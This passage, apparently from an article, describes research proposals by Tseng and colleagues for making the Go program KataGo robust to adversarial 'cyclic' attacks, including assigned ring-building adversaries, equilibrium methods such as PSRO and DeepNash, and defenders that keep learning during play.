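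Now that researchers know about rings, they could use the same method in Go by assigning each adversary a kind of ring to build, such as large or small, or with or without an eye. Without an assignment, an adversary tends to settle on the first kind that works. Assigned adversaries could cover far more of the possibilities, which Tseng and colleagues think adversarial training needs. This would still be a patch for rings, but a much more thorough one.

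To find weaknesses that aren't on any list, Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that aim for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One method, PSRO, starts with a population of agents and works out the best mixture of them. It then trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Another, DeepNash, approximates an equilibrium directly and has learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a larger game tree than Go.

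In theory, these methods should discover something like the cyclic attack on their own and train the agent to resist it. In practice, this would take a lot of computation. PSRO still relies on each new agent finding the weakness, and the original cyclic adversary took more than 2,000 GPU-days to find it. A population method would have to run many such searches, most of which would probably find nothing.

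Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the defender keep learning while people attack it. An attacker can normally practise against a frozen copy of KataGo indefinitely. If the program changed in response, a trick might stop working before the attacker had perfected it. Libratus did a version of this by repairing itself overnight. This defence would be harder to use for a program like KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and practise on it privately.
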